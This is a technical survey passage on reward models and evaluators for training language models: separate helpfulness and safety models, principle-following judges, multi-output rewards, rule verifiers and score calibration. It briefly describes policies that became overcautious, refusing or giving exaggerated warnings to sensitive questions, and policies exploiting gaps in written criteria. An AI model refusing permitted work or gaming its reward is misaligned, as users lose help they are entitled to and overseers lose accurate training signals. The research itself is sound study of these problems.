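| Both, range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Compared with the specialists, the pooled model with one score was about 4 points worse on helpfulness and preferred the harmful response almost seven times as often. However, the harmlessness specialist was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A developer with two specialists would still need a rule for deciding which score counts, and these results don't include a pair combined that way.

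Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained a single model to return a range of possible scores for each response. The range is wide where the labels conflict, such as for a response that is helpful but harmful. Judging each response by the low end of its range cut the preference for harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss on helpfulness. That is still well above the harmlessness specialist's 3.7%, but the method works without a record of which criterion each annotator used. Separate models need that record, and it may not exist if annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

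### Separate labels and separate thresholds

The first engineering argument for separate models is that they can be trained on clearer labels. Annotators asked for one overall preference each have to decide how to trade helpfulness against safety. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators instead ranked responses to the same prompts once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other on 69.00% of the helpfulness labels and 66.53% of the safety labels, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. In spot checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. This is a good reason to ask annotators about each criterion separately, though one model with two scores could also learn from those labels.

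Separate scores also let developers set a limit on one criterion without changing the other. Meta did this for Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models from 2023, by training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), explains that the two aims sometimes conflict. It adds that a single model would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as choose the better response. During training, the reward for a response was

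R = safety score, if the prompt is marked as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

R = helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta then rescaled the result and subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the original policy. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but this threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. A developer could catch more by raising the threshold and accepting more false alarms, without retraining either model.

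The rule can also turn a small difference in safety score into a large difference in reward. Suppose two responses to an unmarked prompt both have a helpfulness score of 0.9, but one has a safety score of 0.14 and the other 0.16. Before rescaling, their rewards are 0.14 and 0.9. Separate models give the developer control over conflicts between criteria, but the developer still has to decide how to resolve them.

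Meta's accuracy figures are often the most direct evidence of how far the two models specialised. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with Meta's annotators. In "clear pairs", the annotator rated the chosen response significantly better.

| Test set | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Helpfulness, clear pairs | 80.7 | 64.6 |
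| Safety, all pairs | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Safety, clear pairs | 89.9 | 94.3 |

Each model does best on its own criterion. The safety model is far behind on helpfulness, but the helpfulness model is only 1.7 points behind on safety across all pairs. This may be because the helpfulness model also learned from many safety comparisons, whereas helpfulness data made up only 10% of the safety model's training mixture. Even that 10% improved the safety model's accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe.

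So neither model specialized entirely in one criterion, and the helpfulness model shows that one model can learn a good deal about both. Meta published comparisons of the two models with each other and with outside models, but not with a single model trained on all of its data, so the results don't establish that one model would have done worse.

### Turning harmlessness into a limit

Dai and colleagues went further and treated harmlessness as a constraint on training. Their reward model scores helpfulness, and a separate *cost model* gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Comparisons between responses don't fix a score's absolute level, so they can't show where harm begins. Annotators therefore also marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. Additional terms in the cost model's loss push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of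 safe responses below it.

The policy then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost within a limit:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Here R is the reward, C is the cost, E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses, and *d* is a number the developer sets to control how strict the limit is. In training, the limit becomes a penalty of λ times the cost. λ rises when the average cost is too high, which gives harm more weight, and falls once the policy meets the limit, so that helpfulness gets more weight.

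To test the moving penalty, Dai and colleagues kept the same two models but fixed the weight on cost at seven values between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one criterion but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the moving penalty, with GPT-4 as the judge. This supports keeping two scores, because a developer can't adjust the balance between criteria after merging them into a single score.

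The evidence for two *models* is less direct. Dai and colleagues also ran conventional training on a single overall preference, using responses from the first round of their experiment. The resulting policy became noticeably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports a similar advantage for separate labels on three more starting models. In both cases, the better-performing method had different labels, an extra model and a different way of balancing the criteria, so it is unclear which change mattered, or whether a single network with two outputs would have worked as well.

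The full procedure produced a safer policy. Over three rounds, the share of responses annotators considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and ratings of helpfulness rose. From the second round on, the researchers also added prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, so the improvement didn't come from the separate models alone.

Later work has found problems with the cost model and the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that comparison training forces the cost model to assign one of two harmless responses a higher cost than the other. In principle, both costs can still be below zero, and training on the safe and unsafe labels pushes them there. But the paper gives examples of safe responses that the original cost model classified as unsafe. It replaces that model with one fine-tuned directly on labelled examples.

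*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained policy will meet the limit. The limit also applies to an average, so very safe responses can offset a few harmful ones. Both weaknesses lie in how Safe RLHF uses the split, and researchers have continued to build on the split itself. For example, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost during generation, without changing the policy's weights.

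### Tracing a failure to its source

Developers can also use separate scores to see what has gone wrong. Dai and colleagues plotted the reward and cost of each response after every round of training. The first round mainly reduced cost, while the third mainly increased reward and kept most responses harmless. With a single score, a developer would have seen an improvement in each case but not which criterion had improved.

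But a developer can sometimes get this information from one model. Earlier in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave exaggerated responses to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. They plotted the single model's scores separately for helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness scores still had room to rise, which showed that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

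The labels were part of the cause. Because the crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at each turn, their conversations contained few examples of a very good reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the danger and tries to change the user's mind. A policy can also score well on harmful requests by learning to say it can't answer, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by increasing the share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. Training a separate harmlessness model on the same labels would not have supplied the missing examples.

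This kind of diagnosis works only if the developer can sort prompts by criterion. If every response has to be both correct and brief, sorting the prompts won't show which criterion the policy is neglecting, so the developer needs a separate score for each criterion.

### How newer training systems divide the reward

Some newer systems use different rewards depending on how an answer can be checked. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, reports that DeepSeek-V3's reinforcement learning stage combined rule-based and model-based rewards, chosen by problem type. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, describes a reward for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 based only on whether the final answer is correct, and lists low cost and high reliability as the main advantages of such rewards.

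Fixed rules couldn't cover everything, though. To build a set of 600,000 reasoning examples for R1, DeepSeek used V3, a general language model, to evaluate and filter the samples that rules could not verify. GLM-5 also combines fixed rules with learned evaluators.

This division differs from Meta's, which gave each of two conflicting criteria its own learned model. A program that compares a final answer with a known result can take less compute and be more reliable than any learned evaluator, so developers have reason to use one even if a single model could judge everything else. The fact that these systems use several reward sources is therefore weak evidence that different criteria need separate learned evaluators.

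## The case for one model that is told the criterion

The conflict over the boiling-water question arose because the evaluator saw only the question and the answer. It disappears if the evaluator also receives the criterion *c* and computes r(x, y, c). Then both of these can hold at once, because they compare scores for different inputs:

r(x, A, correctness) > r(x, B, correctness)

r(x, B, brevity) > r(x, A, brevity)

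FARE already works partly this way, since its prompts name the task and contain a rubric. Other methods differ mainly in whether a developer writes *c* or the evaluator infers it from the question. Inferring *c* brings back part of the original problem whenever the question doesn't show what the user wants.

### A principle written by the developer

RewardAnything scores a response to a prompt according to a principle in plain language. To build it, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style. One principle, for example, favours clear and concise language without jargon. They used 150 of the principles for training and kept the other 50 for a benchmark, RABench, which therefore tests the model on principles it has never seen. The training works as follows:

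1. Several language models answer a prompt while trying to follow a given principle.
2. Four strong models each score the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they follow the principle, and rank them.
3. An algorithm finds the longest ranking in which enough of the judges (for instance, three of the four) support the order of every pair.
4. The evaluator, which starts as the general model Qwen3-8B, reads the principle, the prompt and all the answers. It writes out its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking.
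5. Reinforcement learning rewards evaluations that are close to the judges' consensus.

The reward in the last step penalises some errors more than others. If the consensus scores for three answers are 5, 2 and 1, it penalises swapping the first two more than swapping the last two. The training set has only about 4,000 examples, equivalent to 173,000 ordinary pairs.

An evaluator given a principle may ignore it and score answers by their general quality. On RABench, RewardAnything orders 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the original Qwen3-8B and between 63.0% and 71.4% for three scalar reward models. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy fell to 67.4%, so RewardAnything does use them. However, this also means that an evaluator can get two-thirds of the pairs right without reading any principle. The best scalar model scored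 only four points higher, which is little evidence that it followed the principles at all.

Seeing principles in the training data isn't enough to learn to follow them. A version trained to imitate the same examples, without reinforcement learning, scored 62.3%, well below the untrained Qwen3-8B. RABench may overstate RewardAnything's performance, because the same four judges supplied RewardAnything's training labels and the benchmark's initial rankings, although two people checked each ranking and Yu and colleagues kept only those that both accepted. GPT-4.1, one of the four judges, scored 82.5% with a prompt alone. RMGAP is another benchmark that tests whether reward models follow stated preferences.

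A stated principle can also correct reward models' known bias toward detailed, heavily formatted answers. The hard part of RM-Bench pairs a correct, concise answer with a wrong one that has more detail and formatting. Given a principle that puts factual accuracy ahead of style and length, RewardAnything scored 84.4%, against 74.4% for Qwen3-8B and 52.6% for a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Yu and colleagues also gave the principle to other reward models, but took some of the comparison scores from earlier papers.

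In theory, adding a new criterion only requires writing it down. Yu and colleagues tried this with one detailed safety principle, under which a model should refuse harmful requests, seldom refuse safe ones, and reply gently with alternatives. They used RewardAnything as the reward model to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts, with no new preference labels. The trained policy refused slightly fewer safe requests than before and gave more constructive refusals of unsafe ones.

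### Letting the evaluator write the criteria

Developers who need to judge many kinds of question may not want to write a principle for each. At DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained an evaluator called DeepSeek-GRM to write its own. It reads the question *x* and the answers, and the same weights θ produce both the principles and the critique:

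principles ~ p_θ(x, answers)

critique ~ r_θ(x, answers, principles)

The critique ends with a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer.

Before training the model, Liu and colleagues tested whether such principles help. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with principles it had written itself, and 77.8% with a filtered set of principles that had led to correct verdicts. Gemma-2-27B, a weaker model, scored 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0% under the same conditions. Good principles therefore help, but a model can't be relied on to write them without training. The filtering required the correct verdicts, which an evaluator doesn't have when it judges new answers.

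The first of two training stages fine-tunes Gemma-2-27B by rejection sampling, as in FARE's training, but leaves out questions that the model always gets right. Because some questions are too hard for the model, Liu and colleagues also ran a version of the prompt that reveals the best answer. This hint sometimes led the model to cut its critique short, especially on reasoning tasks. The second stage trains the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning. The reward is +1 if the best answer receives the highest score and −1 if it doesn't. For a single answer, the score has to match the label exactly. As with FARE, the reward depends only on the verdict, so the model also receives +1 when it writes a poor principle that happens to favour the right answer.

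The finished model can judge the same answers many times, with new principles each time, and add up the scores:

total score of answer *i* = S(i, 1) + S(i, 2) + … + S(i, k)

Suppose the evaluator judges the two boiling-water answers three times. It gives A and B scores of 9 and 7 when it writes a principle about accuracy, 5 and 9 for brevity, and 9 and 4 for usefulness at high altitude. A wins by 23 to 20. But if a fourth judgment also used brevity and gave the same scores as the first brevity judgment, B would win by 29 to 28. The number of judgments that use a criterion therefore acts as its weight.

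Some of these judgments will be poor, so Liu and colleagues trained a second model, the *meta reward model*, to predict which ones are correct. With 32 judgments, the system adds up the scores from only the 16 that this model rates highest. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks, and accuracy on one of them, PPE Correctness, where answers are objectively right or wrong. The Bradley-Terry model was trained from the same base model on all the compatible training data.

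| Evaluator | Four benchmarks | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model, one fixed score | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, sum of 32 judgments | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 judgments | 72.8 | 63.2 |

A single judgment averaged 67.5 without principles, 2.4 points lower than with them. The filtered sum did best overall, but it needs 32 generated judgments and a second model, and the simple scalar model still beat it on PPE Correctness. Written principles seem to help most when what counts as a good answer varies, and much less when the answer only has to be correct.

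DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles after seeing the answers. If it judges two answers separately, it may hold them to different standards. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, avoid this by having the evaluator write the criteria from the question alone, then apply the same criteria to each answer. They first tested the idea by prompting Qwen3-Max in three ways:

| Benchmark | Answers per question | No explicit criteria | Criteria written for each answer | Criteria written from the question alone |
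|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

Hu and colleagues point out that shared criteria helped more when there were more answers to compare. That fits their explanation, although the benchmarks also differ in content and difficulty.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, CE-RM-4B, with separate rewards for the criteria and the evaluations. For each training question, the model writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to evaluate the chosen answer twice and the rejected answer twice. Suppose that under one set the chosen answer scores 8 and 7, and the rejected answer 7.5 and 6. The chosen answer wins three of the four comparisons, so the criteria earn a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave the chosen answer 8 earns 1, because 8 beats both of the rejected answer's scores,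 and the one that gave it 7 earns 0.5, because 7 beats only one of them.

CE-RM-4B averaged 77.4 on five benchmarks after reinforcement learning on about 5,700 preference pairs. The average was 72.7 when the model wrote only one set of criteria per training question, with four evaluations of each answer. With several sets, training can favour those that separate good answers from bad, though the one-set version also learned from fewer samples in total.

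Neither model can recover information that the question lacks. Yu and colleagues criticize DeepSeek-GRM for this reason, since people with different preferences can reasonably rank the same answers differently. An evaluator that writes its own criterion for the boiling-water question has to guess whether the user cares more about precision or brevity, but a developer who knows can tell the evaluator which matters more.

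### Several scores from one network

A criterion doesn't have to be written in words. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs, each for a fixed criterion such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model and froze its weights. They then added the other parts:

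1. A linear layer learns to predict 19 ratings from the network's internal state. Its training data are absolute ratings, which, unlike preference labels, record how much better one answer is than another.
2. Most of the ratings rise with length, so a correction subtracts some of the verbosity score from each one: r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r(verbosity). Wang and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset.
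3. A small network called a *gate* reads the prompt and returns 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum R(x, y) = Σ wᵢ(x) × r′ᵢ(x, y).

The gate learns from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. It can give safety a large weight for a dangerous request and a small one for a mathematics problem. Training the linear layer needed only a CPU, and training the gate needed a single graphics card.

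On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it started from and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. Most of the gain came from hard chat comparisons (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. These figures combine the effects of the 19 outputs, the gate and the extra training data, so they don't show how much separating the criteria contributed.

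There is some evidence that ArmoRM also forms preferences differently from a single-output reward model. *reward-lens* (2026) measured how far through a network's layers a preference between two answers takes shape. In a single-output Skywork reward model, this happened about 90% of the way through. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average and varied much more between pairs of answers, which the paper attributes to the multiple outputs and the gate. The two models were also trained differently, which could explain part of the contrast.

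On the boiling-water question, ArmoRM can score answer A higher for correctness and answer B higher for brevity (with the verbosity output reversed). But its gate takes only the prompt as input, so it always combines the scores for this question with the same weights. A developer who wants a different balance has to bypass the gate and set the weights directly.

### Choosing between specialists, or averaging them

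Developers can also train specialists separately and combine them afterwards. With *routing*, a trained classifier sends each prompt to one of several reward models. In *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024) trained a small reward model for each of five datasets and a router to choose between them. In a lighter version, the specialists share one language model, and the router switches between *adapters*, which are small sets of added weights.

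| System | Total parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One large reward model | 435 million | 0.6972 |
| One smaller reward model | 185 million | 0.6948 |
| Five specialists and a router | 1,110 million | 0.7003 |
| Shared model with switched adapters | 197 million | 0.6975 |

Namgoong and colleagues treat scores that differ by less than 0.02 as statistically similar, and by that rule all four systems tie. Two of the datasets could hardly have distinguished them anyway, because every system scored about 50% on one and more than 99% on the other. Routing didn't save parameters either, since a single smaller model did about as well as the adapters. The remaining advantage of routing is that a developer can add a domain by training one new specialist and retraining the router, without changing the existing specialists.

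*Merging* produces a single model by averaging the weights of several. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, merged a general reward model with a language model for mathematics or code. The language model had never learned to score answers, so this method needs no preference labels from experts in the domain. For most of the network, the merged weights are

θ(merged) = λ × θ(language model) + (1 − λ) × θ(reward model)

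and the final scoring layer comes from the reward model alone. With λ = 0.35, merging in a mathematics model called MAmmoTH raised accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics comparisons from 68.2% to 85.2%. Accuracy on code rose from 78.9% to 84.1%, while hard chat comparisons fell from 47.6% to 44.7%. Merging the reward model with both the mathematics model and a code model gave 85.2% on mathematics and 83.0% on code.

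The method requires models that share an architecture, and Lin and colleagues used ones that had started from the same weights. Choosing λ takes a small set of labelled comparisons from the domain, and accuracy drops if λ is too large. These labels seem more useful for choosing λ than for training. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model on such a set for mathematics, its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics comparisons barely changed, at 68.7%.

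Merging can also combine judging tasks instead of domains. Prometheus 2, for example, merges a model trained to compare answers with one trained to rate them. DogeRM, however, returns a single score from the prompt and the answer. It can be better at scoring mathematics answers than the original reward model, but it can't switch from scoring correctness to scoring brevity.

Routing and merging partly support the case for separate training, since both start with models that were trained separately. A router also keeps them separate in use, so the user sees one system but the developer still maintains several specialists. Merging supports the case less. If the skills needed for mathematics and chat were incompatible, averaging the weights should have ruined at least one of them, but DogeRM gained 17 points on mathematics and lost about 3 on hard chat. Separate training was convenient for DogeRM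 because suitable language models already existed, but the result doesn't show that it was necessary.

### A verdict for every rule

An AI agent may have to follow far more criteria than ArmoRM's 19. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* that a chatbot run by New York City was subject to more than 2,000 rules. They built a verifier, the VFM, that checks many written criteria at once. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a response cites the regulation it applies, and the verifier answers yes, no or not applicable.

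Checking many criteria takes a lot of compute, mainly because the model rereads the same conversation for each one. The VFM processes the conversation and the response once, stores the result, and attaches each criterion to it as a separate branch. A mask gives each branch access to the stored result but not to the other branches, so a verdict doesn't depend on which other criteria are in the list or on their order. A small layer at the end of each branch gives probabilities for the three verdicts.

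The VFM learned from about 394,000 examples with 321,000 different criteria, all labelled by other models. On one H100 graphics card, the 4-billion-parameter version checked 1,000 criteria against a text of about 4,000 tokens in 1.81 seconds. An ordinary judge of the same size, running on similar software, would have needed about 6.8 seconds. The speed comes from reusing the stored text, which doesn't require a special verifier. When Pitis and colleagues ran the models on serving software that reuses shared text automatically, a judge that answered in one token and the VFM's underlying network each took about 8.1 seconds.

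The accuracy test used synthetic conversations and 52 criteria based on five regulations. After fine-tuning on 2,247 examples, the VFM reached 88.8%, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 had no such examples, so it had to work out when each rule applied. The same base model without the broad training on criteria reached 88.2% after the same fine-tuning, only 0.6 points below the VFM. On regulations left out of the fine-tuning data, the VFM's lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 4.9 points to 2.2 (77.7% against 75.5%). Without fine-tuning, the VFM scored only 68.3% on the main test. The VFM can accept a new criterion as a sentence, but it still needed labelled examples from similar rules to give accurate verdicts.

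Pitis and colleagues also compared the VFM with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read the internal state of a frozen network. A probe takes very little compute to run, but each criterion (or type of criterion) needs its own. The table uses each benchmark's usual measure, and higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | What the verifier checks | Linear probes | Fine-tuned VFM |
|---|---|---|---|
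| BeaverTails | Whether a response is harmful | 81.2 | 82.6 |
| PRM800K | Whether a step in a mathematical solution is valid | 76.7 | 82.1 |
| IFEval | Whether a response obeys constraints such as a minimum length | 83.5 | 95.1 |
| ContractNLI | What a contract stipulates | 47.6 | 84.2 |

The gap is small for the single harm criterion and very large for contracts, where the verifier has to check 17 different statements. This suggests that a frozen network doesn't always expose the information a simple classifier needs, which could be a problem for designs like ArmoRM. But the comparison doesn't cleanly test one model against many, because Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned the whole VFM for each benchmark. Specialists also remained competitive: a safety model of similar size scored 85.4 on BeaverTails after training on far more safety data.

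Errors on real conversations were more serious. On 50 recorded insurance calls, the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter models judged 19% to 26% of the actual violations to be compliant, usually with high confidence. Pitis and colleagues recommend using the VFM for monitoring and deciding what to escalate, rather than for enforcing rules on its own.

### What a new criterion costs

These methods differ in how much they share and in how much work a new criterion or domain creates for the developer:

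| Method | Shared | Specific to a criterion or domain | Cost of adding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAnything | All weights | A written principle | Writing the principle |
| DeepSeek-GRM | All weights | Principles the model writes for each set of answers | No new training, but extra text to generate for every judgment |
| CE-RM | All weights | Criteria the model writes once per question | No new training, but extra text to generate for every question |
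| ArmoRM | The frozen network | One output and its weight | Rated examples, a new output and a retrained gate |
| Routing | Nothing, or a base model if the specialists are adapters | One reward model or adapter per domain | Preference data, a new specialist and a retrained router |
| DogeRM | All weights after merging | A language model for the domain before merging | A compatible language model and a small validation set |
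| VFM | All weights and the stored text | A written yes-or-no question | Writing the question, and often labelled examples for fine-tuning |

### Wrong and missing criteria

A written criterion can leave out something important, and an evaluator that follows it will then miss the same thing. A policy trained with that evaluator may learn to exploit the gap. CE-RM's prompt lets the evaluator adjust its final score when an answer has a merit or fault that the criteria don't cover. This makes the evaluator less dependent on a complete list, but it also brings back some of the inconsistency that shared criteria were meant to remove.

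Translating a rule into a form the verifier can use may also lose information. DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations with AI agents, pairs each conversation with about 14 rules. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to turn every rule into one or more yes-or-no questions. When Gemma 4 26B, a general model, judged the conversations, its F1 score fell from 0.922 with the original rules to 0.807 with the questions. F1 accounts for both missed violations and false alarms. One possible reason for the drop is that a conversation fails if it breaks any rule, so more questions create more chances for a false alarm.

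A second judge can catch some of these errors. The VFM alone scored 0.885 on DynaBench, and it ranked a violated rule among its top three in every conversation that contained a violation. When Pitis and colleagues passed only those three rules to Gemma, the combined system scored 0.946, better than either model alone. The combined system may do less well on rules that are harder to find than DynaBench's.

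### Who sets the weights

Even perfectly accurate scores for correctness and brevity wouldn't settle which boiling-water answer is better overall. Someone also has to decide how much each criterion counts, and every method includes such a decision. On DynaBench, a conversation fails if it breaks a single rule, however minor. DeepSeek-GRM adds up its scores, which gives more weight to the criteria it happens to write most often.

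ArmoRM's gate learns its weights from preference pairs, so it can have the same voting problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe. The model still outputs 19 separate scores, so a developer can see how the gate balances the criteria and change that balance, but the default balance reflects the preferences of whoever supplied the labels.

Developers can also choose the weights themselves. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) mixes pairs of ArmoRM's outputs in a proportion fixed in advance and trains policies on the result. It then tests those policies on five of the outputs, three of which were not used in training, because the preferences that matter in use may differ from those a developer planned for.

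A developer can state priorities in a written principle, such as "accuracy first, then brevity". Yu and colleagues compared several ways of phrasing a principle on RM-Bench and found that clear priorities and structured rules generally gave the best results. If a principle only lists accuracy and brevity, the evaluator could favor either one, and the developer may not notice which.

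## Does a model that ranks well also score well?

An evaluator that has the right criterion can still fail when it is put to a different use. The tutoring service in the first section has to decide whether an answer is good enough to show a pupil, and an evaluator that has only learned to rank answers may be no help with that decision.

### Why comparisons leave the scale open

Adding the same amount to both scores in a pair leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, and the amount can be different for every prompt. Let g(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt *x*, and define new scores

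r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + g(x)

The loss for a pair under the new scores is

−log σ(r′(x, chosen) − r′(x, rejected))

= −log σ(r(x, chosen) + g(x) − r(x, rejected) − g(x))

= −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

which is the original loss. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so g(x) always cancels. Infinitely many reward models, each with its own scale, therefore fit the same comparisons equally well, and more comparisons of this kind don't narrow the choice.

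Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four answers:

| Prompt | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.5 | 1.7 |

The model ranks both pairs perfectly. A developer who wants to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones has to choose a pass mark:

| Pass mark | Scores that pass | Answers classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 or lower | All four | 2 of 4 |
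| Above −1.5, up to 0.2 | 2.0, 0.5 and 0.2 | 3 of 4 |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.5 | 2.0 and 0.5 | 2 of 4 |
| Above 0.5, up to 2.0 | 2.0 | 3 of 4 |
| Above 2.0 | None | 2 of 4 |

No pass mark classifies all four answers correctly, because the wrong answer to prompt 1 scores higher than the correct answer to prompt 2. Subtracting 1 from both scores for prompt 1 would change them to 1.0 and −0.5, and a pass mark of 0 would then separate correct from wrong answers on both prompts. But the gap between the two scores would still be 1.5, so the loss would be the same, and training on comparisons does not favor scores that a single pass mark can separate.

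Labels that mark each answer as correct or incorrect do favour the shifted scores over the original ones. Under the verifier loss from the first section, with *q* equal to σ(score), the two answers to prompt 1 have a total loss of 1.10 with the original scores and 0.79 after the subtraction. The comparison loss is the same for both sets of scores. Dai and colleagues' cost model used safe and unsafe labels in the same way, to set a zero point that comparisons couldn't provide.

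A developer without such labels could try adding a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. This would work in the example, where the scores would become 0.75 and −0.75 for prompt 1, and 0.85 and −0.85 for prompt 2. But it assumes that every pair contains one good answer and one bad one. If both answers to a third prompt are correct and annotators slightly prefer one, the penalty pushes the other below zero, so the developer would reject a correct answer.

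Benchmarks that only compare answers to the same prompt can't detect a shifted scale either. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* that their 26-billion-parameter generative judge outperforms a 235-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench. That benchmark tests which answers to a prompt a judge prefers, so the result doesn't show whether the judge's scores mean the same thing from one prompt to the next.

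Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking either. An evaluator that gave all four answers in the example a 50% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated, since half of them are correct on each prompt, but useless for choosing between them. A developer who needs a model to both rank and score well therefore has to train and test for both abilities.

### When a judge's scores and verdicts conflict

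The shift argument applies to models that learn only from comparisons. A generative evaluator can both rate answers and choose between them, but its ratings and choices may not agree. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on about 10,800 pairs of responses to questions from two chat benchmarks. A judge rated responses from 1 to 5 and also compared them directly. The paper counted a conflict if the higher-rated response didn't win the comparison, or if one of two equally rated responses won.

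With Llama-3.1-70B, a general language model from Meta, as the judge, 23.32% of the pairs were in conflict. TrustJudge reduces this figure by changing how the judge's ratings are read:

1. The judge rates a response on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100.
2. Instead of taking the single rating the judge writes, the method reads the probability that the judge assigns to every possible rating.
3. It normalises these probabilities so that they add up to 1, and uses them to calculate a weighted average.
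4. It converts the average back to the original scale.

An older method, G-Eval, also weights ratings by their probabilities but doesn't normalise them. The table shows the percentage of pairs in conflict.

| Judge | Plain rating from 1 to 5 | G-Eval weighting | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65 | 29.50 | 29.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73 | 25.31 | 23.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32 | 15.77 | 14.89 |
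| GPT-4o | 27.95 | 23.18 | 22.60 |

For Llama-3.1-70B, the older weighting accounted for 7.55 of the 8.43 points of improvement. TrustJudge's own additions lowered the rate by the other 0.88 points.

Coarse scales look worse because a pair can count as a conflict even when both responses get the same rating. Suppose a judge assigns response A a 60% probability of deserving a 4 and a 40% probability of deserving a 5. For response B, it assigns 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 3. The most likely rating is 4 for both, so if A wins the direct comparison, the pair counts as a conflict. But the weighted averages of the same probabilities are 4.4 and 3.6, which agree with the comparison. The 23.32% therefore includes both true reversals, where the lower-rated response wins, and pairs that the scale was too coarse to separate.

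A tie in the comparison also counts as a conflict if the responses have unequal ratings. The standard procedure runs each comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and records a tie if the verdicts differ. A judge that favours whichever response comes first will therefore produce many ties.

Fewer conflicts also don't mean the scores are more accurate. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer than the plain rating to the human-verified score in only 51.77% of cases for Llama-3.1-70B and 45.41% for Llama-3.2-3B. Wang and colleagues also used the method to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting policy won 24.16% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, compared with 20.93% when plain five-point ratings were used to choose the data. This suggests that finer scores carry some useful information.

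Some conflicts are unavoidable because the comparisons contradict each other. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can match all three preferences, because they would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). The same problem arises if the judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. Wang and colleagues found such contradictions in 15.22% of sets of five responses judged by Llama-3.1-70B, and most involved ties. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and differing verdicts counted as a tie. Adding up the judge's probabilities from both orders instead cut the figure to 4.40%.

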